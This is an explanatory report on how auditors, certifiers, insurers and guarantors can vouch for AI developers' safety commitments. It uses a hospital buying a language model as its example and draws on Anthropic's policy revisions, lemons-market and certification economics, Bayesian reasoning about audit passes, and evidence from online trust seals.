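# Third-party verification and guarantees of AI developers' safety commitments

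## What a buyer cannot check about an AI developer's promises

Third-party verification and guarantees are arrangements in which someone other than an AI developer vouches for its safety commitments, which are its stated promises about how it will test, secure, release, monitor or hold back its AI systems. These third parties include assessors (outside auditors, evaluators or reviewers who examine a developer's claims), certification bodies, government testers, insurers, and state agencies that sign the contract in the supplier's place. Some give the buyer information, while others pay or do the work themselves if the developer breaks its promise. A hospital with an auditor's report knows more than it did before, but the report alone doesn't entitle it to payment from anyone if the developer later changes course.

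Suppose such a hospital is choosing a language model to summarise patient records and answer staff questions about drugs. The developer it prefers has published a frontier safety framework, which describes how a company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These frameworks cover testing for severe risks, security, product safeguards and internal accountability. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that now have one in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

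Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with precautions. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises filters that screen for dangerous content, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

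Anthropic wrote its policy for catastrophes on the scale of existential threats, so it leaves out most of the hospital's own concerns, such as a wrong drug dose. The hospital reads the policy partly for the risks it does cover, such as theft of the model, and partly as evidence of what sort of company Anthropic is.

### Why the hospital cannot see compliance

Most of the evidence is confidential, and some of it should be, because a full description of the filters would help people get around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may use their riskiest systems only internally, where customers can't test them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It redacts parts of its public Risk Reports for reasons that include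 intellectual property and public safety.

Access alone would not be enough, because the evidence is also hard to interpret. METR received a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, along with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day before the filing,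 it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But whether some of the policy's precautions are needed depends on judgements of this kind, which a hospital's procurement office is not equipped to evaluate.

The evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer replaces models, adjusts the software around them and changes its filters. The hospital may sign for one model in spring and be running another by autumn.

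Some promises are so vague that even researchers have difficulty determining whether a company has kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found such commitments when it scored twelve companies' frameworks. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### Three questions inside one doubt

Counterparty doubt is a buyer's uncertainty about whether the other side can keep its promise, is keeping it now, and will continue to keep it. Evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging the others.

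A buyer cannot check whether a developer is able to keep its promises, and a company may promise in good faith something that nobody knows how to do. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

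A buyer mostly depends on a developer's own reports to know whether it is keeping its promises. In October 2024, Anthropic listed places where it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six so that teams would not rush. Its candour counts in its favour, but an outsider cannot tell whether the list was complete. More recently, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its filters that would match or beat the outsiders in its reward programme. In October 2026, it declared the goal complete ahead of schedule in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It may well be right, but it ran the comparison itself.

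Even a thorough inspection today can't establish whether the developer will still be keeping its current promise next year, because the developer may change the promise itself.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into levels, and the company promised to have the right level in place before its models became capable enough to need it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities get ahead of safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge.

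Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. It also said its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. The safeguards it had sketched for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone, and it did not want to solve that by weakening their definitions until they were easy to meet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also report the argument that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since a declaration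 would trigger very burdensome measures or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and two conditional promises to delay development. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

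The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still came round to a fairly positive view of the change, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer openness about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow.

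Whether the rewrite was a breach depends on what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. The clause he refers to was in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was firmer than it was.

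For a buyer, this defence is about as troubling as the charge. If the company was always free to withdraw the pledge, buyers could never rely on it still applying a year later. The same is true of the current text. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight trust. The company commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so customers may get no notice, and they have no say in the changes. Anthropic issued four further versions between April and July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened the policy. In April, the company gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

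A developer that drops a promise may still do what it had promised. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown to improve safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed pre-training (the first large stage of building a model) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters to customers waiting for an upgrade, such as a hospital. On either account, customers learned of the decision when the company chose to announce it.

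### How companies treated their promises to the White House

The best study of voluntary promises across many companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments ranged from red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) to watermarking AI-generated images. The researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

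The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.)

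A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they caught the company breaking its word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has decent reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. The hospital therefore cannot judge how well Meta protects its models from Meta's zero on securing model weights. High scores also need careful reading. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and provenance, but many of them earned the points because they make no audio or image models, so the commitment required nothing of them. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got its point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on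 its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So the 53% measures how much companies chose to disclose by the end of 2024, and actual compliance could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publicly report what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

### Information and compensation

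A buyer who wants more than the developer's word can look for several things, and sellers do not always keep the names apart.

| Term | Meaning | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking whether a specific claim is true against evidence, for instance whether the developer ran its tests before release | Information |
| Audit | Verification of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information and ending in a reported conclusion | Information |
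| Certificate | A certification body's statement that an organisation or product met a published standard | Information |
| Warranty | The seller's own contractual promise that something is or will be so, with a remedy if it is not | A remedy from the seller |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's specified losses, such as the cost of a patient's lawsuit | Compensation from whoever gave the promise |
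| Guarantee | A third party's promise to perform or pay if the supplier fails to do what it owes | Performance or compensation from the third party |
| Insurance | An insurer's promise, in return for a premium, to pay for specified losses | Compensation, if the policy covers the buyer |

Every item in the table has a scope, meaning the systems, claims, sites and period it covers. If an audit covers one model in May, the hospital still has to guess about the model it receives in October. Insurance needs a further check because a policy the developer buys for itself primarily protects the developer. The hospital benefits only if the policy names it or the payout leaves the developer able to pay the hospital's claim.

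Information alone does not oblige anyone to act. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults that the testers find. Compensation may cover the hospital's losses after a failure, but the hospital may not have known beforehand how likely the failure was.

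The hospital can ordinarily sue for damages for breach only of what the developer promised it, and a safety framework is not a contract with the hospital. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and addresses it to the public. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks, but developers owe that duty to the state, and it doesn't by itself give customers a claim for damages. A false public statement that induced the sale may support a different sort of claim, depending on the jurisdiction. The hospital can protect itself better by writing the safeguards it relies on into its purchase agreement, along with a requirement that the developer give notice of changes and a right to end the agreement. The developer's board could still rewrite the public policy, but the hospital would have a claim if it found out that the developer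 had dropped those safeguards.

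## How an outside voucher changes a buyer's estimate

A hospital that writes safeguards into its purchase agreement still has to decide whether to sign and how much to pay. If it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will offer both the same price, and the careful ones will earn nothing extra for their spending on testing and security. Akerlof (1970) analyzed this problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"*.

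In Akerlof's model, owners know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and buyers will pay just 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars won't sell, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

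Akerlof chose cars as his example because they are easy to understand, and he did not claim that his model of the market was realistic. The market for AI has not collapsed. A hospital can test how well an AI model summarises records but not how well the developer guards the model's weights, so the developer's spending on security is more likely to go unrewarded.

Akerlof lists institutions that help, including guarantees, licences and brand names. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less. He also says that merchants who can recognise a good car and guarantee it can earn up to the full difference between what owners ask and what buyers will pay.

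### Why careful sellers can't always prove it

A careful seller might try to solve the problem by disclosing its product's quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Every seller therefore discloses everything, even a monopolist with a poor product and no repeat customers.

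Grossman's argument that buyers will assume the worst about a silent seller only works if the seller knows its own quality, disclosure does it no harm, and anyone can easily check the claim afterwards. It would be a mistake to assume that the companies that scored zero on securing model weights in the White House study had little or no security, because a developer that described its security in detail would be helping thieves. Some developers also don't know how safe their models are, so one that has found something bad can keep quiet and be mistaken for one that doesn't know.

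Grossman acknowledges that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and he asks readers to treat his case against mandatory disclosure "with extreme caution". He also thinks disclosure laws can be useful when buyers don't know what to ask, which is roughly the position of a hospital buying a frontier model.

An assessor can get around some of this by examining the confidential evidence and publishing only a conclusion.

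### How much a pass should move the buyer

Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that a supplier is keeping its safety commitment, and that an assessor passes 95% of compliant suppliers and 30% of non-compliant ones. The 30% is the assessor's false-pass rate.

Out of 100 such suppliers, 60 comply and 57 of those pass. The other 40 don't comply, but 12 of them pass anyway. So 57 of the 69 suppliers that pass are compliant, or about 83%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

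P(complies | pass) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40) ≈ 0.83

With a false-pass rate of 80%, 32 of the non-compliant suppliers pass and only 64% of all passing suppliers are compliant, so the hospital learns almost nothing from a favourable report. To raise that share to 95%, it would need an assessor with a false-pass rate of 7.5%. Avoiding wrongful failures of compliant suppliers matters much less to the buyer. If the assessor in the 83% example passed every compliant supplier instead of 95% of them, the 83% would rise by less than one percentage point.

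A fail would be more informative than a pass, since it would cut the hospital's estimate from 60% to about 10%. But if the developer commissions the assessment and decides whether to publish it, the hospital may see only passes. If a non-compliant developer quietly tries three assessors, each with a 30% false-pass rate and independent errors, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers. A hospital that knew developers did this should put compliance at about 70% after seeing a single pass, not 83%.

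If the hospital instead requires passes from two independent assessors, its estimate rises to 94%. That figure is too high if both assessors relied on the same documents from the developer, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes. The estimate also applies only to what the assessors checked.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier that sells its services may not want to publish everything it finds. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

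Suppose that the values of products to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $10m, and that each seller knows the value of its own product. The certifier charges a flat fee. If it publishes exact values, sellers whose products are worth less than the fee don't pay for certification. The certifier then earns the most by charging $5m, which half the sellers pay, for an average of $2.5m per seller in the market.

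Now suppose it gives every applicant the same certificate. If all the sellers apply, a certified product sells for the average value, $5m. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, like Grossman's unlabelled box, so every seller is willing to pay up to $5m for the certificate. The certifier earns twice as much by revealing nothing. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, explain that strong sellers value an accurate certificate more than weak ones do, so a certifier with a flat fee can collect the same high fee from all of them only by giving them the same certificate. Buyers aren't deceived, since they pay what the average product is worth, but they learn nothing about the particular product they are getting.

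This result depends on the certifier's position. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, showed that even a monopolist may gain from revealing more if buyers have rough estimates of their own, as a large company with its own testing team might. Pollrich and Strausz found that a certifier can publish everything and earn just as much if it is allowed to charge more for better certificates. Regulators distrust such fees because they reward inflated grades, and made this complaint about credit rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, requiring a flat fee leaves buyers with less information but does not reduce trade.

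Sellers may also prefer a test that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* gives familiar examples. Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label in the United States shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives expected consumption and cost.

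In Lizzeri's model, sellers can't change their quality, but an AI developer decides how much to spend on safety. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information, because sellers otherwise have no incentive to improve. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier raises quality in this setting, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves. AI assessors therefore seem unlikely to issue certificates as uninformative as the one in the example. Still, a hospital that receives only a passing result has good reason to ask for the findings behind it.

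### What a guarantee does to the expected loss

An assessor changes the hospital's estimate of how likely a failure is, while a guarantor changes how much of the loss the hospital bears. One formula covers both:

Expected uncovered loss = P(non-compliance) × P(harm if non-compliant) × (loss − P(guarantor pays) × the lesser of cap and loss)

Suppose a non-compliant supplier has a 10% chance of causing the hospital a $10m loss. A guarantor promises to cover up to $4m of that loss, and there is a 90% chance that it will pay. If the loss occurs, the guarantor's expected payment is $3.6m, which leaves the hospital to bear $6.4m on average.

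| | Chance of non-compliance | Average loss left if harm occurs | Expected uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 40% | $10m | $0.40m |
| Audit alone, after a pass | 17% | $10m | $0.17m |
| Guarantee alone | 40% | $6.4m | $0.26m |
| Both | 17% | $6.4m | $0.11m |

The audit does better than the guarantee here, but small changes would reverse the order. With a false-pass rate of 80%, the audit alone leaves an expected loss of $0.36m. Even with the better assessor, the guarantee does better if its cap is above about $6.3m.

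The hospital's expected loss falls to $0.17m when the supplier passes the audit, but the audit hasn't made the supplier any safer. Had the supplier failed, the expected loss from going ahead would have been $0.90m, and the average over passes and fails is the same $0.40m as before the audit. The audit saves the hospital money only if the hospital is prepared to walk away or demand changes after a fail. A guarantee, by contrast, is useful even to a hospital that has no alternative supplier.

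An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, and the hospital will face only one of them. If things go wrong after a clean audit, it bears the full $10m. If a guarantor pays, the loss falls to $6m, which could matter a great deal if losing $10m would bankrupt the hospital. The formula leaves out the price of each service and any harm a supplier causes while keeping all its promises.

### When the offer of a warranty is evidence

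A warranty is the seller's own promise, so the hospital may learn something from the seller's willingness to make it. Suppose two developers are considering a $4m warranty. The safe one expects to pay out on 1% of its contracts, at an average cost of $0.04m per contract. The risky one expects to pay out on 10%, at an average cost of $0.4m. If buyers will pay $0.2m more for a product with the warranty, the safe developer gains $0.16m per contract by offering it, while the risky one would lose $0.2m. Only the safe developer makes the offer, so buyers can infer that it is safe.

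Economists call this signalling. It works if a warranty raises the price by between $0.04m and $0.4m. If buyers will pay an extra $0.5m for a warranty, the risky developer will offer one too.

Grossman reaches a different result in a model where buyers dislike risk and can't check quality but can see whether the product broke down. Every seller ends up offering a full warranty, so buyers can't use the warranty to tell good products from bad. They don't need to, because full cover leaves them equally well off with either. They should be suspicious of a seller that offers less, since a good seller would do better offering full cover. On both accounts, a developer that calls a failure very unlikely but refuses to cover it gives buyers some reason for doubt.

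Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common. He observed that people don't usually buy health insurance from their doctor, and that the firm that sells a burglar alarm doesn't sell theft insurance. He thought it mattered who provided the cover, because a seller's terms reflect its own quality. An outside insurer's terms reflect the seller's quality only if the insurer knows which sellers are better and sets its prices accordingly, which he believed was rare. An insurer that charged careful and careless AI developers the same premium would compensate buyers but wouldn't help them tell which developers were careful.

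A guarantee no longer signals safety if the seller can't pay it. If the risky developer has only $1m to lose, its expected cost is 10% of $1m, or $0.1m. That is less than the extra $0.2m in price, so the developer gains by offering the guarantee, and the hospital gets a $4m promise from a company with $1m. A well-funded guarantor would solve the payment problem, but it would restore the signal only if it charged risky developers more.

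Another problem is that the developer's expected bill doesn't rise with losses above the cap. It is the same whether the hospital stands to lose $10m or $1bn, and the warranty covers only 0.4% of a $1bn loss. A developer that prevents ordinary failures but neglects rare disasters can therefore afford the same warranty as one that guards against both.

The price of a warranty also reflects only what the buyer stands to lose. If criminals steal a model and use it against people who have no contract with the developer, the hospital may have no loss to claim for, and those people can't claim under its warranty. The hospital has no commercial reason to pay extra to protect them. This gap is serious for frontier safety frameworks because they mostly address harms to the public.

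Finally, the argument depends on developers knowing how likely a claim is. A developer that sincerely puts the chance at 1% will offer the warranty even if the true figure is 10%. A long record of claims would correct the estimate for common failures, but rare catastrophes don't produce such a record, and tests may be as inconclusive as Anthropic's biological ones were. A warranty against such catastrophes would mainly be evidence that the developer is confident.

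### A test of the theory with online trust seals

Researchers can seldom check whether certificates go to sellers who deserve them, because doing so requires information that buyers lack. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a way to check this for trust seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. A competitor, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

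Edelman measured trustworthiness with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites.

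| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's estimate that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. If an AI certificate had this record, a hospital that thought a developer was 60%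 likely to be trustworthy should lower its estimate to about 40% on seeing the certificate.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the same process that ruined Akerlof's car market. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments and on complaints from users, so untrustworthy sites could get the seal easily and were disproportionately likely to seek it. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change its practices. The 83% in the hospital example is based on the assessor examining every supplier. When suppliers choose whether to apply, the buyer also has to consider who applies. If non-compliant suppliers were a little over three times as likely to apply as compliant ones, the hospital's estimate after a pass would be 60%.

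Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a seal like this, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some users learned slowly or never learned. If so, early members should have been more trustworthy than later ones. He found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not just popular sites. The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because he had to judge past members by their behaviour at the time of his study.

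TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if this is true, the seal could still be a bad sign if enough untrustworthy sites applied. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, his data source.

A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could send hundreds of messages a week and legitimately keep its seal. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. He is probably right, but some of the 50 bad sites may still have met TRUSTe's standard. A hospital would make the same error as those users if it took an information security certificate as evidence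 that a developer had tested its model for help with biological weapons.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members appear more trustworthy than average, but the difference is not statistically significant, with only three untrustworthy sites among them. Edelman writes that the result holds among more complex sites, but the coefficient in his table for those sites is negative. The stricter seal also attracted few customers, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applicants and closed the programme to new ones before the paper came out.

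The website certifiers TRUSTe and BBBOnLine did not offer to compensate anyone they misled. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. TRUSTe earned a fee from a bad site only if it approved the site. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, which would give them a reason to examine sites more carefully.

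He could catch the problem because SiteAdvisor could test websites from outside. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a developer's internal testing or the security of its weights, so a hospital will struggle to learn an AI assessor's false-pass rate. The hospital can at least ask how often the assessor fails developers and what evidence it examined before passing this one.

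## What an audit of a safety commitment examines

Frontier safety frameworks typically include a promise like "we will not deploy a model above our risk threshold without the required safeguards". A hospital would want to know whether this is true, but nobody could verify it as written.

### Turning the promise into a claim that could be false

In a commitment not to deploy a model above a risk threshold without safeguards, "deploy" may mean only selling access to the public, or it may also include a preview for one partner and use by the company's own staff. The "model" could be the trained network alone or the whole product built around it. The "risk threshold" may be a test score or an executive's judgement. The commitment also doesn't specify whether the safeguards have to work only on the day of release or for as long as anyone can use the model.

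The assessor first agrees on a narrower version of the commitment with the company. For an invented developer, it might read: "Between 1 January and 30 June, nobody outside the testing team had access to a model that scored 50% or more on our biological weapons test unless the input filter, the output filter and the account checks were on." The assessor could disprove this claim with two log entries, for example if one showed that a partner got access to such a model on 3 March and the other showed that the output filter went live on 5 March. Releasing a model that the company never tested wouldn't breach the claim, because the model would have no score, so the assessor also needs a second claim that the company tested every model before release.

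Suppose the framework promised "adequate safeguards" without naming them. The company may think a filter that stops 60% of dangerous requests is adequate, while a critic may accept nothing below 99%, and the assessor can't settle the disagreement from records. The assessor can check whether a manager signed a form calling the safeguards adequate, but a customer could easily mistake that for a finding that they were adequate. Someone has to supply a test and a number, such as requiring the filter to stop 95% of the attempts that ten specialists make in two weeks. The company may choose a number it already meets, but if the assessor chooses it, the audit no longer measures the company against its own promise.

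Some real frameworks contain vague commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first framework called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said they "will keep being refined". Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which it could honour by doing nothing. The paper proposes replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the conditions that oblige the company to act. Where a framework stays vague, a reviewer can report that the evidence doesn't allow a conclusion, which a hospital should prefer to a pass.

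### Fixing the criteria and the scope

The criteria for this audit are the company's own rules as they stood during the period audited. Applying them takes some care when they change often. For example, an auditor examining Anthropic for the first half of 2026 would have to apply several versions of its policy in turn.

Scope causes more trouble. In their proposal for auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", conclusions that are right about what was examined but wrong about the company. An assessor might test the public chatbot with every filter on, while employees use the same model without filters. The company might relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. Safeguards that hold up in a single chat can fail when software chains many calls to the model together. A company with a well-defended public service may also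 store its model weights carelessly, allowing a thief to run the model without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the whole company as the main object, even when a particular audit covers only part of it. This is why the invented claim above includes partners and employees. The claim doesn't cover theft, and the auditors should state this in their report.

### Obtaining and testing the evidence

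The claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. The table applies the sources and methods described by Homewood et al. and Brundage et al.

| What the assessor has to establish | Records | Tests | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of models and users is complete | Release logs, partner agreements, records of computing use | Compare computing use with the declared training runs and releases | Engineers and product staff, about which models they use themselves |
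| The company tested each model and scored it correctly | Results, exact prompts, scoring rules | Rerun a sample of the tests, including on a version without safeguards | The people who ran the tests |
| The safeguards were on | Filter settings, monitoring data, incident reports | Attack the live product; check that it matches the version on paper | On-call engineers |
| They were on before anyone had access | Release checklists, approval emails, times in system logs | Trace one release from start to finish | Whoever approved the release, and anyone who objected |

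Rerunning a test often turns up faults. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier developers, mentions errors in the original code, biased scoring, and models whose results shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt. An assessor should also ask whether the test measures the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens, for example, may show only that a model knows general microbiology.

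Assessors rarely have time to check everything, so they sample. Suppose the invented company made 40 releases in the period and broke its rule in two of them. An assessor who examines 10 releases at random has a 56% chance of missing both breaches. With 20 releases, the chance falls to 24%. Missed breaches raise the false-pass rate, and a hospital that can't learn that rate can still ask about sample size.

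Documents also need someone to explain them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and auditors "need access to people, primarily". But employees may hold back in interviews. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, a wish to protect their pay, and worry about breaking confidentiality agreements among the reasons. Employees may also hold back because, if a review shows that the company knew of a harm and did nothing, a court may later treat that as negligence.

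If a company has no good justification for refusing to hand something over, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Reporting the conclusion and its limits

A useful report on the invented claim might read: "We examined 20 of 40 releases, including releases to staff and partners. In all 20, the three safeguards were on before anyone outside the testing team had access. We relied on the company's own list of releases, and we did not test whether a skilled attacker could get past the filters." A hospital can see from this that the audit would have missed any unlisted release and that the filters may be weak, which it could not learn from the bare statement "The company complies with its framework."

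Brundage and colleagues also ask for the reasoning, exclusions and recommendations, and for a statement of how much confidence the audit supports. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft. The final record should include the company's objections where appropriate, so that readers can see what it disputed and how the auditor responded.

### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues work out how a company could voluntarily commission such an examination of its own framework. They call it a compliance review because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and often a legal duty. When they wrote in May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance for doing them.

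No single kind of firm has all the skills an audit needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models but at that time had never done a compliance review. Law firms can offer attorney-client privilege, which may keep the findings confidential, though this helps the company more than its customers. For anything beyond a basic review, Homewood and colleagues suggest an accounting firm that subcontracts AI specialists. They accept that sharing the work may make it unclear who is accountable for the result.

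The reviewer's information can be sorted into four tiers. For the deployment claim, structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows who is supposed to approve releases. Procedural information, such as an approval email, shows that someone approved the release. Operational information comes from watching the process and talking to the staff who run it. Technical information, such as system logs, shows whether the filter was running. The deeper tiers support firmer findings but expose more confidential information.

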